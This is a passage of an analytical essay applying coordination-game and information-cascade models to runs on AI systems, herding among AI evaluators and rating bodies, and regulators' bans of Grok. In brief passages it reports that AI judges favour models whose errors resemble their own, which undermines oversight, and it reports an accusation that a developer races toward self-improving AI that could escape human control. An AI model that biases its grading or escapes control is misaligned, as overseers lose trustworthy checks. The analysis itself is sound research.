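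Φ⁻¹(θ\*) + (σ_x/σ_z²)(z − θ\*) = √(1 + σ_x²/σ_z²) × Φ⁻¹(c/(b + c)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With b = 1 and c = 3 as before, a private error of 0.2 and a public error of 0.3, the public signal changes the outcome as follows for a system whose true strength is 0.60:

| Public signal | Threshold | Share withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.13 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 95% |
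| 0.70 | 0.89 | Over 99% |

The system is equally strong in every row. When the public signal falls from 0.90 to 0.80, each institution lowers its estimate of the system's strength by only about 0.03, because it gives more weight to its more accurate private reading. But the share of institutions withdrawing jumps from 2 to 95 per cent.

Most of that jump comes from what institutions infer about each other from the news. An institution that reads a bad public report knows that all the others have read it, are closer to leaving as a result, and expect the same of everyone else. It would learn much less about what others have seen from a private report of the same accuracy. If each institution had received its own report with an independent error, the threshold would have stayed at 0.75.

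Morris and Shin measure this effect with a "publicity multiplier". It is the amount of private good news needed to offset public bad news, divided by the amount that would be needed if the public news mattered only as evidence. In the AI example, when the threshold is 0.75, an institution at its cutoff needs a private reading 0.039 better to offset a public signal 0.01 worse. If the public signal mattered only as evidence, an improvement of 0.004 would be enough. The multiplier is therefore about nine.

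Advertising offers some evidence that people value publicity in this way. Morris and Shin describe a 1998 study by Michael Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, where the price per viewer is unusually high. Chwe found that the companies paying this premium tended to sell things people want more when others buy them too, such as computers that need compatible software. These companies benefit when each viewer knows that millions of others are watching, which gives them a reason to pay extra that battery makers don't have.

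Public information can also bring back the several equilibria that private errors removed. Angeletos shows that there is a single equilibrium for every value of the public signal only if

σ_x/σ_z² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

With a private error of 0.2 and a public error of 0.3, the ratio is 0.2/0.09 = 2.22, which meets the condition. A more accurate public signal, with an error of 0.25, raises the ratio to 0.2/0.0625 = 3.2, which does not meet it. Public signals between about 0.73 and 0.81 then allow more than one outcome. At 0.77, for example, the threshold could be 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90. A system of strength 0.60 survives if institutions expect a threshold of 0.10 and falls if they expect 0.90, and the model no longer determines which outcome occurs.

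When public information is very accurate compared with private information, institutions hold almost the same beliefs and can predict each other's behaviour almost perfectly, as in the plain bank model. Private readings that are accurate enough restore the single equilibrium. With a public error of 0.25, the private error has to be below about 0.16. Better disclosure can therefore make it harder to predict whether a run will happen, even though everyone knows more about the system.

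### When complementarity covers only part of the range

In the AI example, each additional withdrawal either makes staying less attractive or leaves it unchanged. A bank run differs once the queue is so long that the bank is bound to run out of money. Depositors who wait will then get nothing, so another person joining the queue cannot hurt them and only lowers the chance that those in the queue are paid.

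In Diamond's example, where the money runs out after 78 withdrawals, withdrawing is worth 1.28 more than waiting if 78 depositors withdraw. If all 100 withdraw, only 78 get their money, so withdrawing is worth 1 on average. The incentive to run is therefore strongest when the bank is about to fail, and it weakens as more depositors withdraw.

The original proofs for global games don't cover this case. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) gave a new proof that requires complementarity only while waiting is the better choice. In their model, depositors receive slightly noisy private signals about how likely the bank's long-term investments are to succeed, and a run occurs if and only if this likelihood is below a single threshold. The proof requires the private errors to be uniformly distributed. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence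 of Credit and Run Risk* later established a single threshold in a banking model under even weaker conditions.

Goldstein and Pauzner also show how a run can be a panic and still follow bad news. Below their threshold, many depositors withdraw only because they fear that others will, but the state of the bank determines whether they have that fear.

Because Goldstein and Pauzner's model has one equilibrium, they could calculate how likely a run is, which Diamond and Dybvig could not do. The more a bank promises to those who withdraw early, the more likely a run becomes. If it promises only what its assets would bring if sold early, runs happen only when selling early is the best use of the assets. Promising more causes some runs that destroy value. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should usually promise a little more than the early sale value, but less than it would if runs were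 impossible.

Customers' decisions to leave an AI system could have the same partial complementarity. If the only good substitute has room for half of the customers, a customer who leaves after most of the others may find it full. The incentive to leave would then be strongest in the middle of a run, as it is at a bank. Goldstein and Pauzner's result suggests that a single threshold could still exist, though nobody has worked it out for these payoffs.

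### Experiments with people

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the best-known laboratory test of the theory. Groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played 16 rounds with ten decisions in each. Heinemann describes the set-up in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. Option A paid a sure amount, either 20 or 50 units. Option B paid Y units, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In one version, ten of the 15 had to choose B when Y was 42, but only five when Y was 62.

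In some sessions everyone saw Y exactly. In others each person saw a private number within 10 of it. The researchers estimated the cutoff above which people chose B:

| Sure payoff and number needed for B | Best cutoff if all cooperate | Predicted, private | Observed, private | Observed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fewer needed | 20 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
| 20, more needed | 20 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
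| 50, fewer needed | 50 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| 50, more needed | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 |

(Heinemann's summary gives 54.0 for the last private figure, but the ten session estimates behind it average 57.0.)

More than 90 per cent of participants used a cutoff, and the cutoffs rose when the sure payoff was higher or B needed more people, as the theory predicts. But people chose B more readily than predicted in three of the four versions, and came closer to the best cooperative result. They also cooperated slightly better when everyone saw Y, although in theory that information allows several equilibria.

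The experiment presents option B as an attack on a currency, but with an AI system, staying is the option that pays off only if enough others choose it. If option B is read as staying, institutions would keep using the system somewhat longer than the formula implies, and shared information would help them do so. However, the public sessions tested exact information, not a noisy report that makes conditions look worse than they are.

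Higher stakes may also make people more cautious. In one session with private information, the researchers paid participants one euro per unit for a single decision in each half. With a sure payoff of 20, the cutoff was about 56, well above the predicted 41.8. One session is weak evidence, but regulators and hospitals have far more at stake than the student participants did.

Later experiments have been less favourable to the theory. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Heinemann that found only limited support for the theory's predictions. It also cites 2021 work by Helland and co-authors, in which models that assume people think only a few steps ahead often explained behaviour better.

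### AI agents as investors

In the investment fund that Anand and colleagues simulated, 30 of the 50 investors were AI agents who could withdraw, and the fund had to sell 1.25 units of assets for every unit it paid out. Each agent was better off withdrawing if the fund's fundamentals were below 0.5 and staying if they were above 0.77, whatever the others did. Between those values, the better choice depended on how many others withdrew. With private signals, theory gives a single cutoff of about 0.57. This is found by averaging the return from staying over every possible number of withdrawals, giving each number equal weight, as in the Laplacian belief.

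The language-model agents, all copies of DeepSeek's R1, switched close to this cutoff whether the private error was at most 0.01 or at most 0.05. The researchers also examined the agents' written reasoning and mapped one case with private signals in detail. In that case, all 30 agents expected the others to follow a cutoff, whereas their beliefs differed when they had no private signals.

This supports the theory less than it appears to. Some agents identified the problem as a global game in their reasoning, so they may have been applying a textbook solution they recalled because the task described private signals. Anand and colleagues tried versions of the task without the financial setting or the equations, but none of those versions included private signals.

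A second group of agents had no textbook knowledge and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. They also switched near the predicted cutoff when the error was at most 0.01, but they withdrew more often than theory predicts when it was at most 0.05. In games where all agents could see the fundamentals and the fund could default, they withdrew even when staying was better whatever the others did, because occasional total losses had taught them to avoid staying. Institutions that have experienced a serious AI failure might overreact similarly, although people can also reason about how rare such failures are.

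### Evidence from coups

Baker and colleagues estimated a global game using data on real coups. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who join it reaches the government's strength, and each potential participant has a noisy private estimate of that strength. The data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and include 839 country-years with a coup attempt, 376 of which had a successful coup.

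The records don't include the number of participants, so the researchers inferred it from descriptions of each coup. They assumed that under 10 per cent of potential participants joined a coup described as a conspiracy, and over 90 per cent joined one described as popular. All 198 conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. Of the 559 cases in between, 55 per cent succeeded.

Coups of unexpected size indicate how much people's private views differ. If everyone saw the government's strength almost perfectly, nearly everyone would join the coups that succeed and hardly anyone would join the ones that fail. The 11 popular coups that failed suggest that people's private estimates of that strength contained substantial error. The estimated error was 1.02 in the simplest version of the model and typically about 1.75 in fuller versions, on a scale where the unexplained variation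 in governments' strength has a standard deviation of 1.

Both figures are below 2.51, the limit for a single equilibrium. But Baker and colleagues assumed from the start that they would be, because their method works only if the model makes one prediction for each case. The estimates show that the data can be fitted under this assumption, but don't establish whether it is true. They also change with the cutoffs for small and large coups.

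In a simulation with more reliable information, the number of coups and their success rate hardly changed, but failed popular coups fell from three to about one. Similarly, the AI example implies that private errors affect who ends up on the wrong side more than whether the system falls.

### Watching each other, safety and small numbers

Institutions around an AI system can often see what the others are doing, which the standard model rules out. In *Observing Actions in Global Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) let each player privately observe the size of an attack relative to the strength of its target. If the error in this observation has a standard deviation below about 0.4, the model again has several equilibria, because people who see a queue forming outside a bank join it and make it longer. People in this queue can still leave before the bank opens. For an AI system, the nearest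 equivalent is perhaps draft decisions or stated intentions that institutions can still reverse. In earlier models where late movers instead observe withdrawals that are already final, those withdrawals are further evidence about the target's strength, and a single equilibrium can survive.

A more basic objection is that θ measures viability, not safety, so institutions in the model care about safety only if it affects survival. A regulator's job requires it to care about safety even when survival is not at stake.

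The model can partly account for safety through the payoffs. Suppose each institution that stays also expects harm of h, whether or not the system survives. With the earlier numbers, staying is worth 1 − h if the system survives and −3 − h if it fails, so the threshold becomes (3 + h)/4. Harm of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80. A system of strength 0.78 would then fall, even though each institution would still gain 0.8 if they all stayed. Once h reaches 1, staying is not worthwhile even if the system is certain to survive, and every institution leaves regardless of what the others do, which is a common shock. Bad safety news can therefore cause a run well before the expected harm alone would give each institution reason to leave.

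The formula also assumes very many small institutions, but a medical AI system may depend on five regulators. With five equal institutions, very small private errors and the same payoffs, an institution at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or all four of the others will leave. If the system can survive three departures but not four, staying fails with probability 1/5 and is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. The threshold is therefore 0.6 instead of 0.75, and a system of strength 0.70 survives. Chance also matters more in a small group, because two unusually low readings out of five can change the result, while in a large group such errors average out.

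Five regulators can also talk to each other. Morris and Shin discuss a version of the two-investor game in which the players first tell each other what they have observed. If each player gains from the other's investment only by investing too, they can report honestly and reach the best joint result. But if each would like the other to invest even when planning to stay out, neither can trust the other's report. A hospital about to drop an AI tool may be in the second position, because it needs the provider to stay in business until it has moved its records.

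## Herding among evaluators and rating bodies

The institutions in a global game decide at the same time, but evaluators usually publish their verdicts on an AI system one after another. A laboratory that tests a system in June can read what others reported in March. Access to earlier results is enough to produce herding, even if no evaluator gains by agreeing with the rest.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first person's tip was, sees that it cancels their own, and goes to A because of the initial 51 per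 cent. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, since the second would have gone to A with either tip, and so is in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

The second person is no worse off for joining the first, but everyone further back in the line misses out on useful information. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

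### How a cascade forms

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often a sequence of decisions goes wrong when each person can see the earlier ones. Their model fits evaluators who judge in turn whether an AI system is safe. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each evaluator runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Evaluators can see earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

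1. The first evaluator reports its own test result.
2. The second evaluator can infer that result. If its own test agrees, it gives the same verdict. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third evaluator repeats them whatever its own test shows, because together they outweigh a single test. This is true even though the second verdict may have come from a coin toss.
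4. The fourth evaluator knows that the third would have given the same verdict in any case. It has learned nothing new, so it also repeats the verdict, as does everyone after it.
5. If the first two verdicts disagree, they cancel out and the third evaluator starts afresh.

After two evaluators, there is a 59.5 per cent chance of a cascade on the right verdict, a 19.5 per cent chance of one on the wrong verdict, and a 21 per cent chance of no cascade yet. A cascade is almost certain by the tenth evaluator. If each test is right with probability p, the chance that the sequence settles on the wrong verdict is

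(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is about 25 per cent when p is 0.7. A long line of evaluators is therefore only slightly more reliable than one evaluator working alone, and much less reliable than a vote among evaluators who can't see each other's verdicts:

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% |
| A long sequence of evaluators who see earlier verdicts | 25% |
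| A majority of 3 independent evaluators | 22% |
| A majority of 5 independent evaluators | 16% |
| A majority of 11 independent evaluators | 8% |

Banerjee points out that people who did not yet know whether they would choose early or late might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Several AI evaluators could do the equivalent by submitting sealed verdicts and publishing them together.

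Who goes first also matters. If the first evaluator is right 71 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, the second should defer to the first, and so should everyone else. The whole sequence is then wrong 29 per cent of the time. If the first evaluator is right only 69 per cent of the time, the second trusts its own test and later evaluators learn from both. By the same logic as above, the sequence is then wrong only about 20 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in general, later participants do better when the first is slightly less accurate than they are, rather than slightly more. A respected government institute that publishes first could therefore leave everyone less well informed than an obscure laboratory would.

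### Why a cascade can reverse

In the example, the probability that the system is safe is 70 per cent after one "safe" verdict and 75 per cent after a second. Eight more "safe" verdicts do not change it. A customer who mistook these ten verdicts for ten independent tests would put the chance of error at about 1 in 4,800 instead of the correct 1 in 4.

Such a consensus is easy to disturb. The two verdicts that started the cascade make the odds about 3 to 1 that the system is safe. If an evaluator's own test shows a danger, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, so the evaluator still reports "safe". A published contrary finding needs to be right only 57 per cent of the time to make that evaluator report a danger instead. From then on, evaluators report their own results again. This is true however many verdicts have accumulated, because all those after the second were copies.

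Breaking a cascade does not always reverse it. If the published finding is as reliable as one evaluator's test and the cascade was wrong, later evaluators switch to the right verdict 62 per cent of the time. If the cascade was right and the finding is misleading, they switch to the wrong verdict 11 per cent of the time.

This fragility distinguishes social learning from strategic complementarity. Each additional customer makes a product's position more secure if customers stay because they share its costs, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note that additional customers add no security if they stay because they are copying each other. An AI system with a thousand customers who each followed an early favourable report could lose them after a finding that would hardly affect it if they had tested the system themselves.

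Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from farming. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3 per cent because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. The episode shows how quickly adopters can abandon a successful product, but it is doubtful evidence of a cascade. Every household could taste the corn for itself, so the growers may have reacted to the same bad taste without copying one another.

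The model also depends on evaluators seeing only each other's verdicts. If they could see each other's test results, a long enough series of contrary results would eventually change the consensus without outside help. AI evaluators often do publish some of their results, though a letter grade or a place in a ranking hides most of the evidence behind it. Cascades also lead to inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour in more general models, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports in its review of three decades of theory.

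### Do people really ignore their own evidence?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose at random between two urns, one holding two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other holding the reverse. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. A private draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in roughly 70 per cent of the rounds where the draws made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

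Later work found that people give their own evidence more weight than they should under the theory. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although any odds above even should have been enough. According to the 2008 working paper of the same title, participants who should have followed others earned 53 per cent of what they could have, barely more than by guessing.

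In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias. They argued that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the actual draws, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. Using the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others in 60 per cent of the cases where it paid to do so, rather than 44 per cent. These participants earned 87 per cent of the possible amount. The estimated odds needed to make people abandon their own signal fell to about 1.6 to 1.

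In the example above, when two verdicts contradict an evaluator's own test, the odds against the test are only 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant in the evaluator's place would probably stick with the test. This would delay the cascade and give later evaluators more information.

Some people count the same evidence twice. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, each participant received a number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers so far. The correct method was to add one's own number to the previous person's estimate, since that already included everything earlier. Three quarters of the participants did this, but the other quarter did not allow for the overlap and so imitated others too much. A hospital makes the same mistake if it treats four favourable reports on an AI tool as independent when three of them cite the fourth.

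These experiments paid students only for correct guesses, so they leave out conformity meant to protect a reputation. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, which Banerjee discusses, managers copy one another to convince their employers that they are competent. A rating body has a similar reason to conform, because it may lose more clients if it is wrong alone than if all its competitors are wrong too.

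### Ratings that change what they measure

A credit rating affects how much a company pays to borrow, which in turn affects whether it can repay. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, by contrast, nothing people said about the urn could change it.

Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits, in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2006), show how this can be useful. In their model, a company can choose a safer or a riskier project. If investors expect the riskier one, they charge a higher interest rate, and the company then has to choose the riskier project to pay it. If they expect the safer one, they charge less, and the company can choose the safer project. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. A rating can determine which expectation investors share if enough large investors have to base their decisions on it, because other investors can then predict what the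 large ones will do and follow them.

The same paper explains why agencies put companies on a "credit watch" before downgrading them. The warning gives a company time to promise repairs and carry them out, and if the company does so, the agency can keep the rating unchanged. An AI evaluator could similarly give a developer a deadline to fix a flaw. The rating would then help improve the system as well as describe it, provided customers cared enough about the rating to make the threat of a downgrade serious.

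Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) examines the danger in the same mechanism. In Manso's model, a downgrade raises a company's interest costs, which makes default more likely. As an invented example, suppose an agency gives a high rating to any company whose chance of default is below 20 per cent. One company has a 15 per cent chance of default with a high rating and a 35 per cent chance with a low one. Either rating would be accurate once issued, so the agency cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

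Now suppose a small setback adds 6 percentage points to the company's chance of default under either rating. With the high rating, the chance would be 21 per cent, just over the limit, so the agency has to give the low rating, which raises it to 41 per cent. Manso shows that even an accurate agency can turn a small shock into a large downgrade or an immediate default. He concludes that agencies should consider how their ratings affect a borrower's survival. He also finds that competition between agencies can lead to more downgrades and defaults.

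The insurer AIG collapsed this way in September 2008. Three large rating agencies downgraded it on the same day, and its contracts then required billions of dollars in extra collateral that it did not have. The American government rescued it the next day. AIG was already in serious trouble, and the downgrades made it worse.

The three agencies may have been reacting to the same facts about AIG rather than to each other. Studies of herding try to separate these explanations by looking at timing. *The Adjustment of Credit Ratings in Advance of Defaults* (2007), by André Güttler and Mark Wahrenburg, examines companies that were rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's and later defaulted. Each agency was more likely to follow the other's downgrades than its upgrades, and harsher changes by one tended to precede harsher changes by the other. This is consistent with imitation, but both agencies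 could also have been responding to the same steady bad news about a company heading for default.

In *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), Stefano Lugo, Annalisa Croce and Robert Faff studied ratings of mortgage securities after the American housing crash. Fitch, the smallest of the three agencies, adjusted its ratings towards those of its larger rivals more than those rivals adjusted theirs towards Fitch's. This pattern is harder to explain by shared news, because an agency's reputation should not matter so much if news alone drove the changes.

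Agencies can also converge on leniency. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as Fitch gained market share, the established agencies issued more favourable ratings that were worse at predicting default. Manso's model predicts that competition has the opposite effect. Rated companies pay the agencies and can take their business elsewhere.

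### What AI evaluators share

A further problem is that AI evaluators may reach the same verdict without having read each other's work, because they often use the same documents, tests and software.

In July 2025, two nonprofits that grade AI companies both ranked Anthropic first. The Future of Life Institute gave it a C+ in its *AI Safety Index*, and the French group SaferAI gave it 35 per cent for risk management. Both relied heavily on what the companies had published about their own safety procedures. Their agreement shows that they read those documents in a similar way, but it would not reveal a company that failed to follow its own procedures. The *AI Safety Index* also drew on Stanford University's HELM safety benchmark, so any flaw in that benchmark would also affect the index.

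Even a prominent benchmark can contain many errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had compiled from experts' questions. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to these questions. Several ranking firms include this exam in their scores, so its wrong answers affect all of those scores.

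Government institutes also share methods. The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and the British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other evaluators and companies have adopted. Shared software makes results easier to reproduce, and a joint test can be better than two small ones, but the result is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

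AI models that grade other AI models make the overlap worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. An evaluator that replaces one AI judge with a panel of five may therefore gain less than it expects.

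Averaging evaluators' ratings adds less precision when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between errors is r, then by a standard statistical formula the average of n ratings is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ratings. With 11 evaluators and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, that is 2.75 independent ratings. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation among organisations that evaluate AI systems.

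### A cascade that starts from an AI label

Shared evidence and copying can also combine. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied news readers who see an AI-generated label indicating whether a story is probably true. Each reader also has a private impression and can see what earlier readers decided.

The main result, called the "Gateway" condition, is that the first reader should follow the label if it is at least as accurate as a reader's own impression. That reader's judgment then reveals nothing new, so the second reader should follow the label too, as should every later reader. A thousand readers may agree without their judgments reflecting any of their private impressions. If the label is less accurate than a reader's impression, the first few readers act on their own impressions and can sometimes correct the label.

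A more accurate label can therefore make the group less accurate. Suppose readers are right 70 per cent of the time. If they treat the label as weak evidence, they reach the right conclusion 89 per cent of the time when the label is right and 62 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If they all defer to it, these figures become 100 per cent and zero. Deferring gives better results overall only if the label is right more than 84.5 per cent of the time, but each reader has reason to defer once it is right 70 per cent of the time.

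Lu and colleagues compared the theory with an earlier experiment, which had produced 480 sequences of 11 judgments each. The AI label was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants' own impressions about 51.5 per cent, barely better than chance. The average participant gave the label about half the weight of their own impression, although perfectly rational participants would all have followed it. The label still counted for as much as three or four other people's judgments, and for about six when it came before participants had formed an impression. A minority gave the label more weight than their own view and followed it immediately.

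Groups shown a wrong AI label reached the right conclusion well under half the time, compared with about 54 per cent for groups shown no label. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more damage than relying too little on a strong one. Showing different people labels from different AI models kept the group better informed.

These participants were judging news stories, and professional evaluators have more expertise and time. But evaluators would face the same kind of problem if several of them began by running the same automated safety test. Each might do some work of its own and still give the shared result too much weight. Using different tests would help only if the tests had different errors.

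### Has an AI rating had consequences?

Manso's feedback occurs only if a bad rating harms the company. In finance, regulation caused part of that harm. From the 1970s, American rules let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and later rules used ratings to limit what some funds could buy. A downgrade could then force investors to sell, even if they disagreed with it. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, partly to weaken this effect.

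No safety index or benchmark score appears to have triggered a penalty in an AI contract or an order from a regulator yet. Customers use benchmarks when choosing a model, but a lower score does not oblige them to stop using it. An index published twice a year is also a poor basis for a contract when companies replace their models every few months.

Evaluations of AI systems are becoming more closely tied to market access and insurance. The European Union's AI Act provides for independent bodies to certify some high-risk systems, and they can suspend or withdraw the certificates that these products need to stay on the market. In the United States, the startup AIUC combines audits against its own safety standard with insurance, so a poor audit could make cover more expensive or unavailable. If contracts and insurance policies came to depend on the same few certificates, the loss of one would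 affect many customers at once, as AIG's downgrade did.

### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, declared that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that its signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

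The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. According to Constantin, the center's specific complaints included that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Institutions that followed the company closely had therefore known about an important part of the case for nine months.

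The number of signatures adds little to this evidence. Everyone signed the same text, later signatories could see many of the earlier names, and signing did not require testing a model or inspecting the company. The variety of the signatories is more informative. They included both safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, and people with such different views are less likely to share a bias. But the statement combines several charges, and we cannot tell from a signature which of them persuaded the signatory. Someone who dislikes Anthropic's lobbying may not be worried about its models. A few signatories also run their own AI companies.

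One signatory was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose highest grade in 2025, a C+, went to Anthropic. The two judgments are compatible, since one company can rank highest even if none is safe. But a customer who knew only the ranking would have a very different impression of the company from one who knew only the statement.

Investors still bought into Anthropic's offering, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That gain was ordinary, because banks usually price an offering low enough for the shares to sell easily. First-day gains for American companies have averaged about 19 per cent since 1980, according to records kept by the economist Jay Ritter. Anthropic's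 gain therefore does not show that investors rejected the statement, since nobody can tell how much the shares would have risen without it.

Later trading could not settle the question because the price moved too much. Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

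Investors may also have believed the statement and bought the shares anyway. They were judging whether Anthropic would make money, and much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on other people. The Center for AI Safety itself complained that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, so the same fact could alarm a signatory and attract a buyer. A shareholder who sells also takes no money out of the company, because the shares pass to someone else, while a customer who cancels reduces its revenue.

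The share price is therefore a poor guide to how customers and regulators will respond. Notice periods and formal hearings slow both down, so a reaction could take months to appear. Anthropic may be more exposed than its competitors because it has made safety part of its appeal. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), critics say that public ownership would test the company's commitment to safety. A hospital that chose Claude for its coding ability has less reason to care about these concerns than one that chose it for Anthropic's reputation.

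Contract renewals during 2027 could provide better evidence. If customers cite the February policy change but leave in a wave only after the statement, when they could have left in March, that would suggest they were responding to other people's judgment of the change, or to the expectation that others would leave. If they instead leave after a new test exposes a dangerous flaw in a Claude model, the statement may have had nothing to do with their decision.

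## How bans and suspensions spread between national regulators

Bans by national regulators are some of the best evidence on whether institutions follow one another, because regulators usually publish the date and the reason. Outsiders rarely learn either when a customer lets a contract lapse. If regulators are reacting to a common shock, those with similar laws should act at about the same time. If they are learning from each other, late movers should have little new evidence of their own. Under complementarity, where a ban becomes more attractive as other regulators adopt one, late movers may follow without changing their opinion of the product.

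### How often an AI incident leads to a restriction

Most AI incidents don't lead to a ban anywhere. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 of the entries. The shares varied by database:

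| Type of response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Restriction on a system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial or market measure | 12.6–15.8% |

The categories in these figures are broader than bans. Restrictions include features that a company removed voluntarily, legal action includes lawsuits and investigations, and financial measures include refunds. When entries without a reported response are included, restrictions of any kind appear in roughly 14 to 18 per cent of the total, although some of the added entries did not describe an incident. The researchers warn that journalists report lawsuits and official orders more readily than quiet internal repairs, which probably inflates the legal and financial shares.

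The paper traces five kinds of incident in detail, including a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented and error-filled articles that the news site CNET wrote with AI. Air Canada had to pay a customer about C$812, but no regulator took the product off the market in any of the five. The bans described below are therefore exceptions.

### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is available on its own website and through Musk's social network, X. Around the start of 2026, users were getting it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

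| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator sends X a formal notice |
| 7 January | X replies |
| 8 January | Malaysia sends a second notice |
| 9 January | X replies again |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a block, which takes effect the next day |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block |
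| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 1 February | Indonesia begins to restore access, with conditions |

Malaysia's regulator had built its own case against Grok before Indonesia acted. It sent a first notice to X and a second to xAI, according to Yusof (2026), in *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) reported that the replies relied mainly on users to report offending images, and that the regulator decided this did not address the risks in the tool's design. Indonesian officials had also examined Grok and initially found that it lacked adequate rules against making pornography from people's photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*.

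Indonesia and Malaysia could easily have blocked Grok in the same week without influencing each other, if each had separately reached the same view. Indonesia's example may have brought Malaysia's decision forward by a few days. But the Malaysian minister, Fahmi Fadzil, gave a local reason in Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026), saying he ordered the restriction after receiving the regulator's report on X's unsatisfactory reply. He also pointed out that Indonesia had blocked Grok and that Britain was examining it, but he said this two days after Malaysia's block, and it may have been more a defence of the decision than a reason for it.

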